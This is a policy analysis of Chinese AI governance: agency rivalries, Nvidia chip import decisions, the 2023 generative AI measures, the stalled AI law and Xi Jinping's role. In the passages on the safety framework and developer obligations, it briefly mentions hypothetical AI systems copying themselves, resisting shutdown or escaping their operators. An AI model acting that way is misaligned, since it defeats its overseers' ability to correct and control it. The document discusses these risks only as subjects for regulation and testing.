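A similar contest followed in 2024, when foreign contacts told China that it would need an AI safety institute to be considered for a new international network of such institutes. Sheehan heard that agencies competed for months over which of them would own it. They settled on an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which he understands to be under the NDRC.

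The Carnegie Endowment describes fierce competition among the agencies, which the CAC won in 2020–22, but it also finds a pattern in what the top leadership wanted. The leadership favored control when it saw China as technologically strong and growth when it saw China as behind. On this account, the leadership's preference largely settled which agency came first, and the agencies then pursued their own priorities within that choice. Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the leadership has been confident in China's technology but has faced a weak economy, and the Carnegie Endowment did not settle which agency leads in this period.

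### Industry, diplomacy and policing

MIIT has never led on AI, but AI policy would be hard to make without it. It promotes AI in manufacturing and telecoms, signs the CAC's main rules and supplies much of the technical work behind them. One of its institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, helps write standards and test products. The ministry also houses the office of a State Council group on the semiconductor industry. The group's head is probably Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who oversees MIIT. The ministry therefore has a direct stake in Chinese chipmakers finding customers. It also manages the bureau that supervises the defence industries.

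The MFA represents China in AI diplomacy and signed none of the domestic rules described so far. Its arms control department is responsible for AI, and the department's head is the coordinator for AI affairs. The ministry cares about China's standing abroad and wants a seat wherever countries write the rules. In May 2024 its North America department led the Chinese side in AI talks with the United States in Geneva. The Carnegie Endowment says the Americans brought some of their most technical people to discuss safety, while the Chinese delegation had other priorities, and the talks stalled.

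Three other ministries have narrower roles, and less is known about what they want. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, who enforce a cybersecurity standard that virtually every company in China must meet. This overlaps with the CAC's work, but the police have officers in every locality. The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls and trade retaliation. The Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, helps test AI for cyber vulnerabilities, according to Sheehan.

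### Contact with foreigners and power at home

Sheehan observes that powerful Chinese officials often lack the experience or inclination to engage with Americans, and that the officials best placed to do so often lack real power. The MFA's diplomats, for example, know how to negotiate, but they would have to persuade the CAC or the NDRC before any promise they made could change what Chinese companies do.

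The CAC has a patron in Cai Qi but, as far as Sheehan knows, little experience of discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. Its foreign contacts have included American technology companies, which it dealt with often in the early 2010s, when they still hoped to enter China, and it hosts an annual internet conference in Wuzhen. The NDRC comes closest to having both a patron and experience with foreign officials, since He Lifeng already negotiates with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. That is one reason Sheehan considers the NDRC a logical choice to lead a Chinese delegation.

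The mismatch arises because China has traditionally left diplomacy to state bodies, while the Party commissions hold more of the power. A foreign negotiator may therefore spend months with officials who understand a proposal but cannot approve it.

### What an international limit might cost them

This table shows what each body might gain or lose from a hypothetical agreement that capped the computing power for training the largest models, made companies declare their chips and admitted foreign inspectors to China. The gains and losses are inferred from each body's duties and record, because official documents list what agencies do but seldom show what officials would trade away.

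| Body | Leader or commission above it | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Cai Qi | Wider testing and licensing powers | Foreigners near its data and censorship systems |
| NDRC | He Lifeng, Ding Xuexiang, Li Qiang | Control over who gets scarce computing power | Slower growth in datacentres and AI use |
| MIIT | Zhang Guoqing | Testing work for its institutes | Fewer orders for Chinese chips, scrutiny of defence industries |
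| MOST | Ding Xuexiang | More demand for its advice, joint research | Limits on its large research projects |
| MFA | Central Foreign Affairs Commission | A treaty to negotiate and manage | Blame abroad if other agencies break the terms |
| Public Security | Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission | New enforcement duties | More work without more control over policy |
| Commerce | He Lifeng | Relief from some American chip controls | Some of its own controls, as part of the price |
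| State Security | Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission | Knowledge of foreign laboratories | Secrecy about Chinese ones |

The position of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) matters most and is the hardest to guess. The NDRC exists to promote growth, and it would lose little from a treaty cap that Chinese companies could not reach for years, since that would mainly restrain the Americans. It would lose more from a cap close to Chinese companies' current level, which would cut into growth. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) favors regulation, but it is not a natural ally of a treaty because its power rests on deciding alone what Chinese models may do, and foreign inspectors would weaken that power.

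### Who decided on Nvidia's chips?

The handling of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025 and 2026 is better evidence of officials' priorities than formal mandates are, because officials had to choose between two goals, more computing power and less dependence on foreign suppliers. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reviews how official media and commentators close to policymakers argued over the chips. Supporters of buying them said that a shortage of computing power was the main constraint on Chinese AI. Opponents feared dependence on a supplier that Washington could cut off, as it had in April 2025 when it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. They also worried that the chips might have hidden security flaws, that Chinese chipmakers would lose customers, and that developers would become tied to Nvidia's software. The review covers published commentary,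 so it does not show which ministry took which side.

Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025. On 15 July the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Notebookcheck's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* summarises the Financial Times's reporting on China's response. Within a week the CAC, citing security, told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new H20 orders. MIIT repeated the message to technology companies, and the NDRC then asked firms to stop buying Nvidia chips altogether.

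The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, but it is public record that the CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. The notice, available in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cites China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Nvidia denied the allegations.

Accounts differ on how strong the summer's instructions were. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) describes notices that discouraged using the chip, most firmly for government or national security work. Perhaps the agencies sent different messages, or reporters spoke to companies that had received different ones.

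In September the government found that Nvidia had broken antitrust law, which the market regulator enforces. Days later the CAC told companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel existing orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of them. Chris Miller of the American Enterprise Institute told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that he was uncertain how much China's political leaders prioritize access to computing power.

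The argument restarted on 8 December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. MIIT and the NDRC immediately called ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to a closed meeting, according to a Chinese technology site cited by All About Industries. The Financial Times, quoted by Trivium China (2025), reported that regulators were discussing a requirement that buyers explain why Chinese chips could not meet their needs.

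The next few weeks look contradictory. In mid-January customs authorities told their agents that the H200 could not enter China, and officials told companies to buy it only if necessary, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. One source called this "basically a ban for now". Two weeks later China approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by the same three companies, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). Which agency gave the approval is unclear. MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) adds that buyers had to buy 30 Chinese chips for every 70 from Nvidia, though no other outlet appears to have confirmed the figure. Wang and Delach note that companies did not turn the approvals into orders because the terms were so restrictive.

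By May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. One Chinese worry was that the chips had to pass through the United States, where someone might tamper with them. In July Chinese officials told companies that they could buy a limited number. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) put the possible total below 200,000, less than half the January figure, and reported that each company had to state how many it wanted and why.

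The first small deliveries of H200 chips arrived in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported batches of about 10,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, with the NDRC approving every purchase. In early November about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to two people cited by Reuters in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Later that month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, without giving a reason.

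Most of this could be the result of a single policy of importing just enough chips to ease the shortage in training while protecting demand for Chinese ones, and adjusting the limit as American terms changed. That fits the leader model, and the Financial Times described the CAC, MIIT and the NDRC as coordinating in 2025. No report identifies an agency that argued for large purchases against the others, and the pressure to buy came mainly from companies.

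The bureaucratic model better explains how the policy was carried out. The CAC used a security summons, the market regulator an antitrust case, the customs service a block at the border and the NDRC a purchase approval. Each used a tool it already had, much as Allison's account of organisational routine would predict. If the reports are right, the CAC controlled the policy in mid-2025 but the NDRC had taken over by August 2026, as the question changed from whether the chips were safe to who should get them. The NDRC has to both expand computing power and reduce reliance on foreign technology, so the sharpest conflict may have been inside one agency.

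Eight months passed between Trump's announcement and the first deliveries, although American reviews caused part of the delay. The NDRC now has a record of how many H200s each approved buyer asked for and why. That record would be a useful start on the chip declaration that an international limit would need, but it leaves out chips that companies buy through intermediaries on the grey market. By the end of October, grey-market sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

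## How does an AI rule get made in China, and how long does it take?

Chinese officials steered the Nvidia purchases mostly through private instructions and case-by-case approvals, which outsiders know about largely from leaks. They make AI regulations more openly. The CAC usually publishes a draft, invites comments and then issues a final text with other agencies, so anyone can compare the two versions, see how long passed between them and check who signed.

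### The policy funnel

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) used this record to trace individual clauses to the people and events behind them. He arranged his findings as a four-layer "policy funnel."

The widest layer is the real world, where a new technology, a business model or an outburst of public anger creates a problem, and the state of the economy limits how much a solution can cost. For the rules on recommendation algorithms, the problem was Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, whose software picked stories for each reader. Party media turned against such apps in 2017. In April 2018, Toutiao disappeared from Chinese app stores for a time, according to *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024).

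The next layer is ideology, meaning Xi's stated views and the Party's worldview, which determines what kind of problem the Party sees. The Party saw Toutiao as a threat to its control of the news, while a regulator elsewhere might have seen a threat to privacy. As far as Sheehan could tell, Xi's contribution to the AI rules was a general direction, such as his 2018 call for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable".

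In the third layer, which Sheehan calls the world of ideas, scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue over what to do. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) gives two examples of their influence. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps pushed riders into dangerous schedules, and within a year the draft rules on algorithms contained protections for such workers. Tencent promoted the dull phrase "deep synthesis" as a substitute for "deepfakes", and regulators put it in the title of their 2022 rule.

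Foreign ideas enter the process at the same point. Chinese analysts followed New York City's rules on algorithmic transparency and discussed a deepfake video made by BuzzFeed News. They also hoped to study the European Union's AI Act before writing their own rules, but the Act took too long, so they went ahead without it.

Finally, the agencies write the rule. The CAC starts by raising an issue with a higher body such as the Central Committee, which in December 2020 called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Once it has approval, the CAC drafts the text, often with help from experts at think tanks under MIIT or MOST. At the end, it brings in other agencies as co-signers, which gives them a stake in the rule and helps with enforcement.

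Sheehan warns that proposals often move back and forth between the layers. Because he started from finished regulations, he could trace the origins of clauses that survived but would rarely see proposals that an agency rejected in private. The rules he traced were also all CAC rules about online services, so the funnel may describe how that agency makes rules better than how China does in general.

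### The generative AI measures of 2023

On 25 November 2022 three agencies signed the deep synthesis rule. Five days later OpenAI released ChatGPT. The new rule technically covered chatbots, but its drafters had been thinking of fake videos, and the visible labels it required do little to stop a chatbot from giving politically awkward answers. The CAC published a draft of a second rule on 11 April 2023.

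According to Sun and Zeng in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, comments on the draft closed on 10 May, the CAC approved a text on 23 May, the joint order followed on 10 July, and the measures took effect on 15 August. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls the three months from draft to publication unusually quick.

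The two texts by the Cyberspace Administration of China differ most on the following points.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve data on the same four points |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
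| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, remove it, correct the model by retraining or similar means and report it, with no deadline |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every service, before it opens to the public | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Work that does not serve the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
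| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Users' real names | Providers must ask for them | Clause deleted |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension |

The changes on training data and output mattered most to developers. The April draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true. No company could do that for text gathered from millions of websites, so every chatbot would have been in breach from its first day. The July text requires companies to make an effort instead, which they can document.

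Other changes were smaller than they look. One deleted clause told providers to collect users' names as the Cybersecurity Law required. That law stayed in force, so deleting the clause did not remove the requirement, although Jia and Wang (2023) concluded in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that people could now apparently use chatbots anonymously. The draft's fines, also dropped, were at most about $14,000, a trivial sum for Baidu, and companies still face penalties under the cybersecurity and data laws.

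A few duties became heavier. Providers now have to report illegal content to the authorities, and Sun and Zeng read the inspection clause as letting officials demand the actual training data and algorithms, whereas the draft asked only for descriptions of them.

The July text also adds three articles that encourage innovation, shared computing power and "tolerant and cautious" supervision. Another added article divides supervision among eight kinds of authority, including the press regulator, which did not sign the text.

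The six agencies that joined the CAC were the NDRC, MOST, MIIT, the ministries of education and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. Sun and Zeng see this as a loss of prominence for the CAC. The move from one author to several is weak evidence of that, because the CAC had also drafted its two earlier rules alone and added co-signers later. The number of co-signers is stronger evidence, since only four agencies, including the CAC, signed the rule on recommendation algorithms and three signed the one on deep synthesis. The NDRC signed neither.

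### Why the agencies softened it

Angela Huyue Zhang, the law professor who described the Toutiao case, thinks the July text "appears to be a compromised product after intense negotiations" between the CAC and other authorities. On her account, the officials who wanted to develop AI prevailed over those who wanted to control it. The weak economy helped them. Youth unemployment passed 20% in June 2023, and a harsh AI rule would have further worried investors, who were still nervous after the 2020–22 campaign against technology companies. She adds that the softer wording was a signal to judges and other regulators to go easy on AI companies.

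Sun and Zeng put more weight on companies and legal experts. They list six companies, including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and research institutes tied to MIIT among those whose views seem to have influenced the revisions. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, while Baidu, which had just released a limited version of its chatbot, lobbied quietly. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar who took part in these debates, summed up the winning argument as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

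More than one of these explanations could be true, and the dates don't show which. The CAC approved its text on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed, and the seven agencies signed the rule 48 days later. If the clauses had already changed by 23 May, companies, scholars or an instruction from above probably led the CAC to change them. If they changed in the following seven weeks, the other agencies are the more likely cause. Outsiders would need to see the May version to know when the clauses changed.

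A purely bureaucratic explanation also leaves out what the top leaders were doing. Jia and Wang point out that the measures appeared one day after Premier Li Qiang met the big internet companies to encourage them. By July the leadership had publicly backed growth, so the agencies that favoured it were arguing for something their superiors already wanted. I think the most natural reading is that the leaders shifted the balance towards growth, and the agencies and companies decided which clauses would be relaxed.

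### The AI law that keeps accelerating

The measures are a departmental order, which ranks below a law. In June 2023, while the agencies were finishing them, the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft AI law for the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* reported that a first draft might not appear until late 2024.

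Scholars were faster. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, published a model law in August 2023. The following spring, a group of law professors circulated Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, whose lead drafters included Zhang Linghan. Their draft would have let developers train on copyrighted material in most cases and made them liable for specified kinds of misuse. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in an AI policy database, dates the proposal to 16 March 2024 and lists special provisions for "critical AI".

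According to the Carnegie Endowment, China put off the comprehensive AI law during its push for growth and preferred to amend its existing rules bit by bit. Part of the law's likely content has since gone into the older Cybersecurity Law. A revision in force since 1 January 2026 supports basic AI research and provides for ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight, according to People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*.

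Officials have talked about the AI law throughout 2026. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) reported that in March Zhao Leji, chairman of the legislature's standing committee, promised more research on AI legislation. In the preface to its legislative plan for the year, issued on 11 May, the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but none of the 14 draft laws the plan lists for submission to the legislature is an AI law, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The same month a vice minister of justice called the legislation a priority, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

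The latest promise followed an NDRC press conference on 3 November. The news outlet Caixin (2026) reported that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation but still had no national AI law. Three and a half years have passed since the first announcement.

The delay could be due to agencies failing to agree, but I have seen no report of a specific dispute over the text. Chinese laws normally take years anyway. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, contrast the three months for the generative AI measures with the several years that laws passed by the National People's Congress can take. The delay may also be deliberate. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University collection on the latest five-year plan, observes that the Chinese state often holds back sweeping legislation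 until problems are highly visible and politically important. On that view, the leaders have chosen to wait and the ministries are waiting too.

### An institute that became an association

The dispute over China's AI safety institute had a more definite cause. In July 2024 a plenum, or full meeting, of the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, but months passed with no sign of a new body. The push for an institute came from outside the agencies. Some of China's leading AI scientists and policy experts wanted one, and the United States was to host the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in November.

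According to Sheehan, the agencies competed for ownership through the late summer and autumn. They settled on the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory and MIIT's telecoms academy. It debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about three months after the meeting that prompted the idea.

Because CnAISDA is an association, its members kept their own staff and powers. That probably made agreement easier, and it explains why Sheehan is unsure whether CnAISDA has any power beyond what its members already had. It is outside the formal government, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body with its own testing programme. CnAISDA has respected scientists, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao, but no one who could order a company to submit its model.

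Sheehan's account relies on what people told him, and the agencies have not published accounts of their own. It is still the best evidence among these cases that a contest between agencies changed the outcome.

### Ethics reviews pass from one ministry to another

The rules on the ethics of science and technology began as a draft that MOST published on 28 July 2021. Eight months later, on 20 March 2022, the Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued a version of it as guidance. They told researchers and companies to set up their own ethics procedures and named AI, the life sciences and medicine as areas of particular concern.

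Such guidance carries great political weight but leaves the details of reviews to later rules. The final regulation, under MIIT, came in 2025, about four years after MOST's first draft.

Binding rules did exist during that time, though. IAEL's *Regulating AI in China* (2024), a chapter in an entertainment lawyers' yearbook, already lists measures on science ethics among the four regulations most relevant to AI. The change of ministry may have caused less delay than the four years suggest. It may have had more effect on what the rule says, because MIIT, the industry ministry, has the job of helping industry grow, and it shaped the rule that company ethics committees now follow.

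### From a list of risks to a technical standard

The 2025 version of the AI Safety and Governance Framework, known as Framework 2.0, is a long classification of AI risks. The first version, of September 2024, already included risks such as false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. Framework 2.0 covers loss of human control, which earlier Chinese documents had also raised. In September 2021, an expert committee connected to MOST wrote that humans should keep control of AI and bear final responsibility for it. TC260, which writes technical standards, has now adopted the idea.

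China's rules on labeling AI-generated content took about two years to go from a voluntary guide to a binding regulation. The committee, TC260, issued the guide in August 2023. Zou and Zhang explain that voluntary guides let regulators see whether companies will adopt a method before it becomes compulsory. In September 2024 the CAC published a draft regulation on labels and a draft mandatory standard. The agencies adopted the regulation in March 2025, and it took effect that September.

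Work on loss of control is near the start of this route. TC260's working group on AI safety, WG9, has a harder job than the people who dealt with labels, because an inspector can see whether a picture has a label. To write a standard on loss of control, WG9 would have to choose which behaviour to test for, such as an AI copying itself or resisting shutdown, and decide what result should stop a release. Researchers worldwide have not yet agreed on such tests.

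### How far the rules bind developers

Framework 2.0 creates no legal duties by itself. Standards are closer to law than their names suggest. TC260's *Basic Security Requirements*, issued in February 2024, cover a chatbot's training data, model and safeguards, and the company's own assessment. Zou and Zhang call them mandatory, and regulators use them as a reference when they judge a provider's security. According to the IAEL chapter, Chinese authorities also refer to such documents when they investigate companies and enforce the law. A company that wants to release a chatbot to the public therefore has a strong reason to follow them, whatever their formal status.

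The CAC controls developers mainly through the filing system, which started quickly. By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval to offer services to the public.

However, the 2023 measures don't cover a laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own use, because of the exemption added in July. That is a serious gap for anyone concerned about loss of control, since an AI could escape its operators before the public used it. Sixteen companies announced safety commitments that go further around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, but those are voluntary. The measures are binding, but Zhang thinks the word "interim" in their title weakens them as a commitment.

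### Nine cases compared

Each start date in this table is the date of the first published draft or, if there was none, of the first public step. For regulations, the finish date is the day officials signed, adopted or published the final text.

| Case | Start | Finish | Elapsed | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 4 months | CAC |
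| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 months | CAC |
| Generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 3 months | CAC |
| Labels for AI content | September 2024 | March 2025 | 6 months | CAC |
| Companion chatbots | Late 2025 | 10 April 2026 | Under 6 months | CAC |
| Safety framework, first to second version | September 2024 | 2025 | About a year | TC260 and CNCERT |
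| CnAISDA | Late summer 2024 | February 2025 | About 6 months | NDRC, reportedly |
| Ethics review rules | 28 July 2021 | 2025 | About 4 years | MOST, then MIIT |
| Comprehensive AI law | June 2023 | Unfinished in December 2026 | 3½ years so far | Unclear |

The CAC finished each of its five rules within ten months of publishing a draft. It could move this quickly because the rules covered services it already policed, reused the same registry and were issued as departmental orders, which do not need a legislative vote. The two slowest cases involved the work of more agencies.

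Counting from the published draft makes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) look faster than it is, because the draft comes late in the process. The rule on recommendation algorithms was finished four months after its draft, but about four years after the Party first complained about Toutiao. Regulators hurried the generative AI measures, but still signed them more than seven months after ChatGPT's release.

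Nine cases also can't show whether rules take a long time because the bureaucracy is slow or because the leaders are in no hurry. If Xi had demanded an AI law by the end of 2024 and the ministries had missed the date, that would be strong evidence for the bureaucratic model, but nobody has reported such a demand. The generative AI measures moved fast when the leaders wanted to reassure companies, which fits the leader model, but the co-signers and lobbyists probably influenced the clauses.

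No finished rule in the table limits how large or capable a model a Chinese company may train. The 2023 measures come closest because they set conditions on training data, though the agencies softened those conditions along with other clauses.

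## How much does Xi Jinping decide himself?

Most specialists agree that Xi Jinping has more personal power than any Chinese leader since Mao Zedong, but they disagree about how much policy he makes himself. His dealings with the other leaders are better evidence on this question than the speed of China's AI rules, which cannot settle it. So are a few cases in which outsiders can trace an instruction, or a sudden change of course, from the top of the system down.

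### The case for the leader model

After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues tried to prevent another dictatorship. They introduced fixed terms, term limits and a retirement age, gave more authority to the ministries and held regular meetings of the Party's top bodies. When Jiang Zemin retired as General Secretary in 2002, he became the first ruler of a communist country to leave office other than through death or a coup, according to *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018) by Susan Shirk, a political scientist and former American diplomat. Shirk argued that Xi was dismantling the system Deng and his colleagues had set up.

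In March 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the two-term limit on the presidency. The vote was more a signal than a legal change, because the presidency is largely ceremonial and the Party had never written down a term limit for the General Secretary, who holds the real power. Shirk gave more weight to Xi's decision five months earlier not to choose a successor to train for the job, which broke with precedent.

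The Standing Committee took longer to change. Shirk noted that in 2017 it still included two men from Jiang's Shanghai network and two with ties to Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor. Even Xi's ally Wang Qishan had to step down under the custom of retiring at 68. That balance ended in October 2022, when Premier Li Keqiang and Wang Yang left at 67, though custom would have let them stay. The new members included Li Qiang, who had been Xi's chief of staff in Zhejiang province; Cai Qi, who had served under him there; and Ding Xuexiang, who had worked for him in Shanghai. Xi chairs the committee's meetings and sets their agendas, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*.

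Colleagues who displease Xi can lose far more than their posts. By late 2017 the Party's discipline commission had punished almost 1.4 million members, by Shirk's count, and Xi had accused six powerful figures of plotting to seize power. The discipline campaign has since reached people who rose under him. In July 2026 the Party expelled Ma Xingrui, who had joined the Politburo in 2022, for corruption and abuse of power, according to Reuters' *China investigates retired top media censor Cai Fuchao*. Ministers therefore have a strong reason not to resist Xi's instructions, and a reason not to bring him bad news.

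Xi also works through the central commissions. The Jamestown Foundation's *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations* lists ten of these bodies, using a Chinese online encyclopedia because the Party has never published an official list. Xi heads five of them. The commissions have no legal means of enforcement and no outside supervisor, so their authority depends heavily on who chairs them.

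Political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz have tried to measure this kind of power with an index. It scores a dictator on questions such as whether he picks the members of the ruling party's top body, whether that body merely approves his decisions, and whether he controls the security services himself. Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman* (2018) used the index to discuss the end of term limits, and the answer in its headline was "not quite". *A era de contrarreforma da China* (2025), an essay in the Portuguese edition of the Journal of Democracy, described an increasingly personalist regime that was reviving one-man rule.

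The index measures power over rivals rather than control over ministries, so a high score is only weak evidence that Xi writes the policy.

### What Xi hands to others

Xi does not chair either of the commissions closest to AI. He handed the cyberspace commission to Cai Qi, the first time since 2012 that he had passed one of his own posts to another official, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping's chief of staff is China's new internet tsar, sources say*. The Party did not announce the change. Outsiders learned that Ding headed the science and technology commission only in June 2024, about fifteen months after its creation, when Xinhua, the state news agency, used the title in a report on one of his speeches.

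A vice premier, Liu He, handled science policy before Ding, a Tsinghua University researcher told the South China Morning Post in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. Xi was therefore not giving up a post of his own. The appointment raised the field's rank, because Liu, unlike Ding, never sat on the Standing Committee.

Neither man is independent of Xi. Cai still answers to Xi, according to the newspaper's sources. He read out a directive from Xi at a cybersecurity meeting in July 2023. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society calls the arrangement "delegated centralisation", in which Xi keeps all his authority but leaves more policymaking to trusted aides. This saves Xi's energy as he ages and lets the blame for mistakes fall on the aides.

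Delegation of this kind supports both models, because an AI rule that Cai approved and Xi never read would have Xi's authority behind it but not his judgement. Xi still chairs the commissions on foreign affairs and on finance and the economy, the second of which has an office run by He Lifeng, so a dispute over growth or a treaty would probably reach Xi sooner than one over chatbots.

In mid-2025 some observers thought Xi was losing control of the commissions. On 30 June the Politburo reviewed new regulations on how they should work. Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations on decision-making, deliberation* (2025) presented the commissions as a way to strengthen the Party's centralized leadership. But the full summary also included an instruction not to take over other bodies' functions, and it left out the usual phrases about Xi as the Party's "core" and his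 Thought as its guide. Jamestown found that only three of the 28 summaries since the 2022 congress had left out both. It concluded that the text could mean either that Xi was increasing his control or that colleagues were making him follow procedure.

Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, doubted that anyone was checking Xi. He thought the regulations were more likely a tool for getting Xi's decisions carried out (Bishop 2025, *June Politburo meeting and study session*). Events that autumn favoured Bishop's view. In October the Central Committee adopted proposals for the next five-year plan, and Xi's explanation of them shows that he led the drafting group, with Li Qiang, Wang Huning, Cai and Ding as deputies. Officials from the ministries and provinces also took part, so even a text that Xi supervised himself was partly their work.

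Xi's time is limited too. *What Xi Jinping's Speeches Tell about His Policy Agenda* (Lim, 2025) summarises a study of more than 10,000 official documents from Xi's first ten years in power. Lim and two colleagues used software that groups words which often occur together into topics, and found about 25. In Xi's second term, the focus narrowed and moved closer to his personal agenda, with more on ideology and Covid-19. They also compared his words with what the state did on the Belt and Road investment programme and the fight against corruption. Words and actions mostly moved together, but with notable discrepancies.

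Xi has rarely focused on AI. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025) identifies two major interventions by Xi, at Politburo sessions in October 2018 and April 2025. In the six and a half years between those sessions, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) finished four of its five AI rules.

Officials therefore have to work out for themselves what Xi wants. Body, in the magazine of a Beijing business school, describes a centre that issues broad, often vague directives and leaves national and local bodies to interpret them. The Diplomat (2023) concluded that Xi cannot escape the fragmentation of Chinese politics, because he relies on the bureaucracy to carry out his policies. Tsai (2026), in *Reshaping the State*, prefers Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard's term "integrated fragmentation". On this view, the commissions under Xi have brought the agencies closer together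 without ending the divisions between them.

### From a study session to AI Plus

The clearest example of Xi's words becoming AI policy is the State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025. Li Qiang had used the name before Xi spoke, announcing an "AI Plus" initiative in his report to the legislature in March 2024. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) dates the launch to the Party's annual economic conference that December and describes the early version as mostly a rallying signal.

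On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these seminars an outside expert lectures, the members discuss the subject, and Xi gives a speech that Xinhua summarises. The lecturer at this one, Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had helped to found an AI institute in 1986, also offered policy advice. In the speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, Xi admitted that China was weak in basic theory and key technologies. He called for domestic chips and software, more AI teaching in schools and help for developing countries. He wanted companies to lead innovation, and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. The summary contains no targets or deadlines.

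On 3 June, 39 days later, MIIT's minister Li Lecheng called a leadership meeting to carry out Xi's "important instructions". *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'* (Johnson, 2025) lists the ministry's tasks: more computing power, AI models for particular industries, factory datasets, technical standards and support for AI companies. The ministry also proposed deepfake detection, ethics rules and oversight of technology risks. Johnson's list does not include schools or developing countries, which are outside MIIT's responsibilities.

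Johnson sees the meeting as the start of a mobilisation in which ministries and private firms must serve a national project. The list also looks like what Allison would expect of a large organisation, since the ministry took from Xi's speech the work it was already equipped to do. But a ministry that was simply obeying Xi would also have kept to its own field, so the meeting does little to show which model is right.

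The State Council published its plan on 26 August. It covers six areas, including science, industry and public administration, and aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Xi's published remarks contain no such figures, so the agencies that drafted the plan probably supplied them. The April session probably sped up a plan that officials were already preparing, since four months is a short time to write one from scratch.

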